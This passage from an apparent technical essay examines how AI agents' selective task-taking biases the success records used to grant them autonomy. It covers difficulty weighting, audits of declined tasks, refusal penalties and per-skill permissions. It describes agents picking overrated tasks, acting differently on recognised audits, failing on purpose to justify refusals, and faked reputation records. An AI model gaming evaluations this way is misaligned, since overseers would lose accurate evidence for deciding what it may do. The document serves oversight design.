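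The covariance formula for success rates also applies to difficulty-weighted scores. If the ratings are right on average across the offered tasks, the bias in estimated ability is the covariance between attempting a task and how much its rating overstates its difficulty, divided by the attempt rate. With weighting, an agent benefits from choosing tasks that are easier than their ratings, rather than tasks that are simply easy.

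This is usually harder, because the agent must judge how wrong a rating is and not just how difficult the task looks. Suppose the rating errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent attempts the half of its tasks it considers most overrated. If it judged the errors perfectly, its estimated ability would be about 0.8 too high, so an agent that succeeds on 73% of typical tasks would appear to succeed on 86%. If the correlation between its guesses and the real errors were only 0.5, it would appear to succeed on 80%.

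Better difficulty ratings reduce the bias because they leave smaller errors to exploit. But even when the ratings are fair, an agent, like a surgeon, may avoid hard tasks if it loses more from one bad run than it gains from a good one. A rule that demotes an agent after a single poor evaluation period has this effect.

### Where difficulty ratings come from

Each common source of ratings tends to overrate different tasks.

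| Source | Main advantage | Tasks it is likely to overrate |
|---|---|---|
| Time people need | Doesn't depend on any agent's choices | Long but routine tasks |
| Other agents' pass rates | Reflects what is hard for agents | Tasks that mostly weak agents, or agents with small budgets, attempted |
| Independent raters | Can read the whole task | Tasks that look advanced to people |
| The agent or its operator | Has the most information about the work | Any task for which they want more credit |

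The time a task takes a human is a good starting point because an operator can measure it before any agent sees the task. How well it predicts success depends on where the tasks come from. Claude.ai users, for example, got much better results on long tasks than METR's tests would suggest. The tasks they chose and the corrections they made may explain the difference, but under a difficulty-weighted score the model would get credit for all of it.

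Using pass rates avoids the assumption that people and agents find the same tasks hard, but the other agents may have chosen their tasks too. If strong agents skip a task and weak ones fail it, its pass rate makes it look harder than it is, as with question 12. Pass rates also depend on the agents' budgets. A rating based on the short screening attempts for First Proof's second round would have made all ten problems look nearly impossible, though systems with more time solved most of them. Pass rates also go out of date once solutions become public and later models can learn them.

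Independent raters can notice difficulties that a label leaves out, such as a missing password or an ambiguous request, but they may still judge by human standards. In Anthropic's data, Claude did almost as well on college-level tasks as on those that needed less than a high school education, so a rater who gave much more credit for the college-level tasks would have overestimated how hard many of them were for Claude. Raters should also judge a task before they know who attempted it or how it ended, because any task looks harder after a good agent has failed at it.

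Letting the agent or its operator rate task difficulty encourages the kind of inflation that Massachusetts found. The agent's view could still be useful if the operator recorded it separately. If the agent expects a task to be easy but its official difficulty rating is high, the rating is worth a second opinion.

An operator can combine the sources by first estimating a task's difficulty from how long it takes humans or how hard raters judge it to be, then correcting that estimate with agents' results. Those results should come from tasks that the agents did not choose, in line with Wainer and Thissen's advice.

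### Scoring systems that faced different questions

ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses difficulty weighting to compare systems that answered different questions. It needs new questions all the time, because a model may already have learned the answers to old ones. Each forecast gets a Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. ForecastBench then fits a model of the form

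Brier score = system's effect + question's effect + chance

and uses the question's effect to adjust for difficulty. If one system scores 0.12 on questions where a typical system would score 0.10, it is 0.02 worse than typical. Another system that scores 0.16 on questions where a typical system would score 0.20 is 0.04 better, although its raw score is worse. To compare two rounds in this way, some systems must have answered questions in both. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the questions had become harder or the forecasters worse.

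The model gives each question the same difficulty for everyone, as the Rasch model does. This would favour specialists in a contest where systems picked their own questions, but it is less of a problem for ForecastBench because its organisers pick them. Suppose a system does 0.05 better than the typical score on sports questions and 0.05 worse on an equal number of economic ones. It is average overall, but if it answered only the sports questions, its adjusted score would be 0.05 better than average.

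## Assigning tasks and auditing refusals in permission schemes

Difficulty weighting corrects a score after the agent or its operator has chosen the tasks. An operator can also act earlier, by deciding which tasks the agent must attempt, checking some of the tasks it declined, setting a penalty for refusals, or limiting the scope of a new permission.

We can compare these repairs using a larger version of the example, with 1,000 offered tasks, 600 easy and 400 hard. The agent declines 350 of the hard tasks and succeeds on 590 of the 650 it attempts. Its recorded success rate is 91% and its full success rate is 73%. The operator wants a success rate of at least 90% before letting the agent act without approval.

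### Taking the choice away

An agent can't choose its tasks if all agents are tested on the same ones. *Soei* (2026), a design for supervising coding agents, grants autonomy for one class of task at a time. The levels of autonomy range from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. An agent gets a level when its results on a fixed set of test tasks meet that level's requirements. It automatically loses the level if its results get worse when the tests are rerun, for example after a model upgrade.

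Such tests cost money every time an operator runs them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports median costs of $22 to $276 per run across seven benchmarks, or about $790 to run all seven once. A single run with an expensive model could cost over $2,800.

Ndzomga found that evaluators could keep only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%, and still rank agents in nearly the same order. The smaller sets were much worse at predicting an agent's full score. The best methods explained 54% to 90% of the variation in full scores, depending on how Ndzomga divided the agents between choosing the tasks and testing the predictions. The smaller sets are good enough for a leaderboard, which only needs the ranking, but a promotion rule with a 90% limit depends on the score itself.

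A fixed test may also differ from the operator's own work. The operator can avoid this by drawing the test from its queue. Suppose it picks 100 of the 1,000 tasks at random and has the agent attempt them all. The example agent would succeed at 73 on average, and would reach 90 in less than one in a thousand such tests. An agent with a true rate of 95% would reach 90 about 99% of the time.

The random draw has to happen before anyone filters the task queue. METR assigned tasks at random, but only after developers had withheld the ones they didn't want to do without AI. If the agent still refuses some of the 100 tasks, the operator can treat those results as missing. Each refusal then widens the range of possible success rates by one percentage point.

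Random assignment would send hard and possibly dangerous tasks to an agent that nobody has reason to trust yet. Most of that risk goes away if the agent only produces drafts that have no outside effect, as it does at the shadow level proposed by Larsen and Moghaddam and in the sandbox tier of *The Digital Apprentice*. If a person does the real task as before, a bad draft wastes only computing and the reviewer's time. Reviewing 100 drafts at 15 minutes each takes 25 hours.

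A draft is a good test when it is the finished product, such as a letter or a classification. It misses more when each step depends on the result of the one before. An agent repairing a server may have to restart a service, see what happens and then decide what to do, but a draft shows only its first step or a plan based on guesses. If a repair takes five steps and each has a 95% chance of going right, a reviewer would approve 95% of the first steps, while the agent would complete only 77% of the repairs. The draft also doesn't show whether the agent would notice a mistake and undo it.

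Reviewers have to judge whether a draft would have worked, and a draft that differs from what the person did isn't necessarily wrong. Running the agent on a copy of the system solves some of these problems, because the agent can act and see the result. Databases are fairly easy to copy, but a copy of the system can't reproduce how a real customer would reply.

### Auditing declined tasks

The agent would have accepted about 65 of the 100 randomly assigned tasks anyway, and the operator already has 650 results from tasks of that kind. In an audit of declined tasks, the operator draws a random sample only from tasks that the agent declined or never received, which have no results yet, and has the agent attempt them.

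Suppose the operator audits 70 of the 350 declined tasks, each with a one-in-five chance of selection. The agent succeeds on 28 of the 70, or 40%. Each audited task represents five declined ones, so the 28 successes count as 140. Adding the 590 successes already on record gives 730 out of 1,000, or 73%.

In general, if π is a declined task's chance of being in the audit,

estimated full success rate = (successes on attempted tasks + sum of 1/π over audited successes) / offered tasks

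Survey statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. Its estimates are correct on average because a task with a one-in-five chance of entering the audit counts five times when it does, which averages out to one. The method requires no assumption about why the agent declined a task.

The margin of error comes mostly from the small audit. The standard error of the audit's 40% is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 70), or 5.9 points. Declined tasks make up 35% of the total, so the standard error of the full rate is 0.35 × 5.9, or about 2 points, and the 95% margin is about 4 points. The full rate is therefore probably between 69% and 77%. Without the audit, it could have been anywhere from 59% to 94%.

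Using only randomly assigned tasks, the operator would need about 470 to get the same margin. The agent would have declined about 165 of them, more than twice as many as in the audit.

The operator can give declined tasks different chances of selection. If 100 of the declined tasks take an hour each to check and the other 250 take ten minutes, the operator might audit 10 of the slow ones and 60 of the quick ones. A success on a slow task would then count as 10 successes, and a success on a quick one as about 4.2. Checking would take 20 hours, compared with about 28 if the operator audited the same number of tasks but used one rate for both groups. But every task needs some chance of selection. If 50 of the declined tasks are too dangerous to attempt even as drafts, the audit provides no information about them, and the range for the full rate widens by 5 points.

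Some refusals are correct whatever the agent's ability, for example when a request needs a manager's permission. *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (2026) labels each test task with whether the agent should escalate it, so that an evaluator can mark a refusal as right or wrong. Suppose 50 of the 350 declined tasks had that label and the agent would succeed on 40% of the other 300. If the 50 escalations count as successes, its full rate would be 76%. Someone other than the agent should assign the labels before seeing what the agent did, because any refusal can seem justified in hindsight.

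### When the audit changes the agent's behaviour

The estimate assumes that the agent works on an audited task as it would on any other. An agent that can recognise an audit might try harder than usual, or fail on purpose so that its refusal looks justified. Every 10-point change in the success rate on audited tasks moves the estimate by 3.5 points. Raising that rate from 40% to 60% would raise the estimate to 80%, and lowering it to 20% would reduce the estimate to 66%.

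The operator can make audits harder to recognise by giving the refused task to a fresh copy of the agent, with no memory of the refusal, and instructing it to attempt the task. The operator should send the same instruction with a random selection of tasks that the agent had accepted, so that the instruction does not reveal which tasks are audits. If the agent's success rate on accepted tasks changes when the instruction is present, the instruction itself is affecting its work. This check would miss an agent that recognises audits in some other way, such as from the kind of task.

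The audit should also give the agent no reason to fail. If the operator punishes refusals that turn out to be unnecessary, an agent protecting its record does better by failing the audit. The operator can remove this incentive by always counting a success in the audit in the agent's favour.

Grading errors matter more in an audit than elsewhere, because each one counts five times. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) warns that an AI auditor may share a model family, tools or safeguards with the agent it checks, and that systems that share these tend to fail together. If such an auditor passes a quarter of the 42 failures, the audit's success rate rises to 55% and the estimate to 78%. Adding AI judges helps less than it seems to if they make the same mistakes.

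Some systems already collect most of the data needed for an audit. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that classifies items and emails the results to the people who deal with them. It acts alone when its confidence is high and sends the rest to an expert for review. If the log kept both the agent's classification and the expert's, the operator could compare them for every low-confidence item with almost no extra work. Ideally, the expert would decide before seeing the agent's classification, because it is easy to simply approve a suggestion.

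### Pricing refusals

An audit measures what the agent could have done with the tasks it declined. The operator can also use the score to influence which tasks the agent declines. Suppose a success earns 1 point, a refusal 0 and a failure minus k. An agent with a chance p of success can expect p − k(1 − p) points from an attempt, which is more than zero when

p > k / (1 + k)

This is the threshold given earlier for a cautious agent, if k is the operator's loss from a failure divided by its gain from a success.

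Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose the same rule for tests of language models. They would state a "confidence target" t in each question's instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, so that answering raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above t. They list a penalty of 2 points for a 75% target, but their formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a 67% target.

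The table gives the points that the example agent can expect from 100 offered tasks.

| Penalty for a failure | Attempt if the chance is above | Attempts everything | Declines 35 hard tasks | Declines all 40 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 73 | 59 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 59.5 | 56 | 55.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 53 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | −8 | 41 | 48 |
| 9 | 90% | −170 | 5 | 30 |

In the first row, the operator counts refusals as failures. Both score zero, so the agent does best by attempting every task, however poor its chances. Attempting the 35 hard tasks produces 14 successes, which raise its score, and 21 failures, which don't lower it. If each success actually gains the operator one point and each failure loses nine, those 35 attempts leave the operator 175 points worse off.

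Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that when a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer, declining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about its chances of being right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a stranger's birthday, where a guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right and "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including the coding test SWE-bench, gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

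An operator who thinks the agent refuses too often can deduct points for refusals. If a success earns 1 point, a failure loses k points and a refusal loses c points, attempting a task gives a higher expected score than refusing when the probability of success, p, is above (k − c)/(1 + k). With a penalty of 1 for failure, adding a penalty of 0.5 for refusal lowers this threshold from 50% to 25%. The threshold reaches zero when the two penalties are equal.

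*TIAR* (2026), a method for training models to abstain, makes the score for a refusal depend on the task. It starts from scores of 1, 0 and −1, and replaces the 0 for abstaining with a reward that is highest when all of the model's attempts at a question fail and lowest when they all succeed. On that scale, the example agent would lose 0.9 points for declining an easy task and gain 0.2 for declining a hard one. In a permission scheme, the success rates used to set these scores would have to come from assigned or audited tasks, because otherwise the agent could influence them.

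### Whether models respond to the price

Telling a model the penalty for wrong answers often has little effect. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering difficult questions as the penalty rose, even when their stated confidence implied that they should abstain. Instructing them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

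Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the threshold from that of the wording. He tested 12 versions of small open models on 500 factual questions. With the threshold at 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When he added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points, although a higher threshold should, if anything, increase abstention. A model that declines often may be responding to the permission to decline rather than to the threshold.

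These were small models, and larger ones may do better. Moon notes that four leading models in a later study by Kalai's group abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than they would have by abstaining on everything.

Training seems to work better than instructions. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to follow whatever confidence target the user states. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate on eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

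They also explain why an earlier attempt had failed. In this kind of training, a model produces a group of answers to the same question and learns from the difference between each answer's score and the group's average. The earlier method divided this difference by the spread of the group's scores. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, and k is the penalty for a wrong answer, the scores lie (1 + k)/2 above and below the average, and the spread is also (1 + k)/2. The division therefore gives 1 and −1 for any k, so the penalty's size has no effect on what the model learns. They left out the division and reduced the penalties at high targets, which had been large enough to make training unstable.

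An operator could instead have the model estimate its chance of success and let a separate program apply the threshold. Moon tried this after adjusting the models' estimates to match their results on the same set of questions. The models then answered 46% of questions at a 50% threshold, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But when he adjusted the estimates using one set of questions and applied the same adjustment to a harder set, the models did worse at the 75% threshold than if they had never answered. An operator would need results from its own tasks to set this up, which assigned and audited tasks could provide.

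Even if the agent ignores the penalty, the points fairly measure what its decisions are worth to the operator, provided that k is right. A single k won't be right for a mixed queue, because a bad draft and a deleted database aren't equally harmful. The penalty also doesn't reveal what the agent could have done with the tasks it declined, and it doesn't affect an operator who holds tasks back. With a penalty of 1, the example agent earns 530 points from 1,000 offered tasks, or 0.53 per task. If the operator leaves the 350 declined tasks off the list, the same work earns 0.82 per task.

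### Limiting the permission to what was tested

If an agent has proved reliable on only some tasks, the operator can permit only those. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied how much an operator gains from keeping a separate reputation for each skill. They used published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps, and treated each of seven apps as a skill.

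The best agent differed between apps. Sending every task to the agent with the best overall record gave a success rate of 48.8%, and sending each task to the best agent for its app gave 54.2%. The 5.4-point gain is probably somewhat too high, because the same results were used both to choose the best agents and to measure their success. On a harder set of tasks, separate reputations improved the average score by only about one point out of 100.

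Dividing a record by skill leaves little evidence for each one. The agents had attempted an average of 24 tasks per app, so a success rate near 50% has a margin of about 20 points. An operator could fill the gaps with results from related skills, which Xia and Wang do with a weight β:

estimated success rate = (successes on this skill + β × successes on related skills) / (attempts at this skill + β × attempts at related skills)

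In the simulations, borrowing helped when agents had very different strengths, agents good at one skill tended to be good at related ones, and there were few direct results. With one attempt per skill, borrowing reduced the loss from choosing the wrong agent by about 40%.

Borrowing from easy-task results can overstate how well an agent that avoids hard tasks would do on them. With Xia and Wang's weight of 0.1 on easy-task results, the example agent's 57 successes on 60 easy tasks and 2 on 5 hard ones give an estimate of 7.7/11, or 70%, for hard tasks, while its true rate is 40%. If it had declined all the hard tasks, the estimate would be 95%, its success rate on easy tasks, because the weight cancels out when there are no hard-task results.

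Xia and Wang show that an attacker can get tasks assigned to an agent by faking its record. A new agent with one faked success at a note-taking app, and no record with the phone app, got a perfect estimated score for phone tasks. The system then assigned it every phone task, although it couldn't do any of them. The loss compared with choosing the best agent rose from 0 to 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. Giving easy results less weight or limiting their number made no difference.

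The defence that worked was to ignore an agent's results on related tasks until it had direct results on the task in question. An attacker can get round this by failing one phone task on purpose, but it then needed 64 successes on easy tasks to win phone tasks again, and after two or more failures even 64 weren't enough. A stricter version seems sensible for permissions, where results on related skills can help an operator decide what to test next but only direct results count towards a promotion.

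A task can also stay the same while its circumstances change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that still applies, using the example of a trading agent tested in normal markets. In a severe disruption, the test results remain accurate but no longer show that the agent can trade safely, so the system might lower its trading limits or require approval for each order. The scheme also rejects orders the agent queued under the earlier permission.

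Narrow permissions take a lot of testing. An operator with 20 skills that wants 70 audited tasks for each needs 1,400 audits.

### Comparing operators who send different tasks

When several operators use the same agent, one operator's results can partly fill the gaps in another's. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) addresses a similar gap in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them, so the recorded outcomes don't represent all defendants. But some judges release more people than others. If courts assign cases roughly at random, the lenient judges' records show what happens to people whom stricter judges would have detained.

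Suppose three operators each receive 1,000 tasks with the same mix and send different shares of the hard ones to the agent.

| Operator | Easy tasks sent | Hard tasks sent | Successes | Recorded success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 50 | 590 | 91% |
| B | 600 | 200 | 650 | 81% |
| C | 600 | 350 | 710 | 75% |

The agent is the same in each row, so the fall from 91% to 75% shows that A's record is selective. It also shows how the agent does on tasks that C sends and A doesn't:

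success rate on the extra tasks = extra successes / extra tasks = (710 − 590) / (950 − 650) = 40%

C's own record shows, without an audit, that the agent's success rate across all tasks is between 71% and 76%. The exact rate depends on how the agent would do on the 50 tasks C held back. If it would also succeed on 40% of those, the rate is 73%.

This works only if the operators receive similar tasks. A bank and a games studio may send different shares of their work to an agent, but we can learn little about either from the difference between their results. It is much better to compare teams that take turns drawing tickets from a shared queue. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) relies on the same condition, that chance largely determines who decides each case.

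The calculation also assumes that the operator who sends more tasks sends every task the other would have sent, plus extra ones. Suppose one operator sends 600 easy and 100 hard tasks, and another sends 550 easy and 250 hard. The second sends 100 more tasks and can expect only 12.5 more successes, so the agent appears to succeed on 12.5% of the extra tasks, although it succeeds on at least 40% of each kind. The estimate is too low because the second operator held back 50 easy tasks that the first one sent.

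Such a pattern can be hard to notice from totals alone. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example of three judges in negligence cases. The judge with the highest overall liability rate, 59%, finds only 5% of careful people liable. The judge with the lowest, 51%, finds 45% of them liable. The first judge is much better at telling careful people from negligent ones, though the totals suggest only that this judge is stricter.

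Comparing operators can't show how an agent would perform on tasks that every operator withholds. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* suggests using the experts' agreement as evidence for these tasks. If every operator keeps merger agreements away from an agent, they may well be right that it would fail, but they may also all be relying on what last year's model could do. An audit would settle whether the agent can handle the agreements.

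### A repaired promotion rule

The original promotion rule looked only at outputs and rewarded a falling correction rate. A repaired version could work as follows.

1. The system logs every task when it arrives, before the agent or operator sorts it, with a label for its kind. The log later records whether the agent attempted, declined or handed back the task, or never received it.
2. The operator audits a random fifth of the tasks without a result, as drafts or in a test copy where necessary. The graders don't know which tasks are audits, and planted errors test whether the graders are paying attention.
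3. The operator sets the penalty k for each kind of task. The required success rate is k/(1 + k), and refusals score zero.
4. A kind of task qualifies if the lower end of the 95% range for its full success rate is above the required rate. Results from other kinds don't count.
5. A person who has seen the number of declined tasks and the audit results authorises the promotion. The permission covers only the kinds that qualified, under the conditions in which the agent was working.

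Suppose a failure costs the operator nine times what a success gains, so the required rate is 90%.

| Kind of task | Offered | Estimated full success rate | 95% range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 95% | 93% to 97% | Agent acts alone |
| Hard | 400 | 40% | 30% to 50% | A person approves each action |
| All tasks together | 1,000 | 73% | 69% to 77% | Would not qualify |

The easy tasks need no audit because the agent attempted them all. On the 400 hard tasks, the agent has 20 recorded successes, and the audit gives an estimated 140 more, for a total of 160. Under this promotion, the expected number of unapproved failures is 30 per 1,000 offered tasks. It would have been 270 if the operator had relied on the 91% recorded success rate and given the agent the whole queue.

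Declining more tasks no longer helps the agent. If it turned down all 400 hard tasks, its recorded success rate would rise to 95%, but the expected estimate of its full rate from an audit of 80 of them would still be 73%. The agent also doesn't have to show improvement, so one that has always been reliable can qualify.

A much better agent could still fail to qualify the first time. Suppose it succeeds on 97% of both kinds of task but keeps declining 350 hard ones out of habit. To qualify for hard tasks, it can fail no more than about 2 of the 70 audited tasks, and it would meet that limit roughly two times in three. If it fails 3, the operator should add more audits to the existing ones instead of starting again. An agent whose true rate is exactly 90% would pass a single test about 2.5% of the time, but with 12 separate tries it would pass at least once about 26% of the time.

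If the tasks had no labels and the agent stayed free to decline, the relevant figure would be the 91% on accepted tasks. The 95% range for that figure starts at about 89%, so the agent would narrowly miss the limit, though it might meet it with a longer record. The operator would have to check again whenever the model changed, because a new version might decline different tasks.

The audits should continue after a promotion, perhaps at a lower rate. Auditing one declined task in 20 would mean about 18 audits per 1,000 offered tasks and a margin of about 8 points, which is small enough to detect a large change in either direction. The operator would also need to check a random sample of the tasks the agent now completes alone, since people no longer see them all.

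The weakest part of the rule is the list of offered tasks. An operator who wants the agent promoted could leave the 350 hard tasks it refused off the list, and the log would show 650 offered tasks, no refusals and a 91% success rate. The separate test for each kind of task would still keep the agent from getting hard tasks, because it succeeded on only 20 of the 50 hard tasks still listed. If the operator hid all 400 hard tasks, the agent would have no direct results on them and couldn't qualify for them either.
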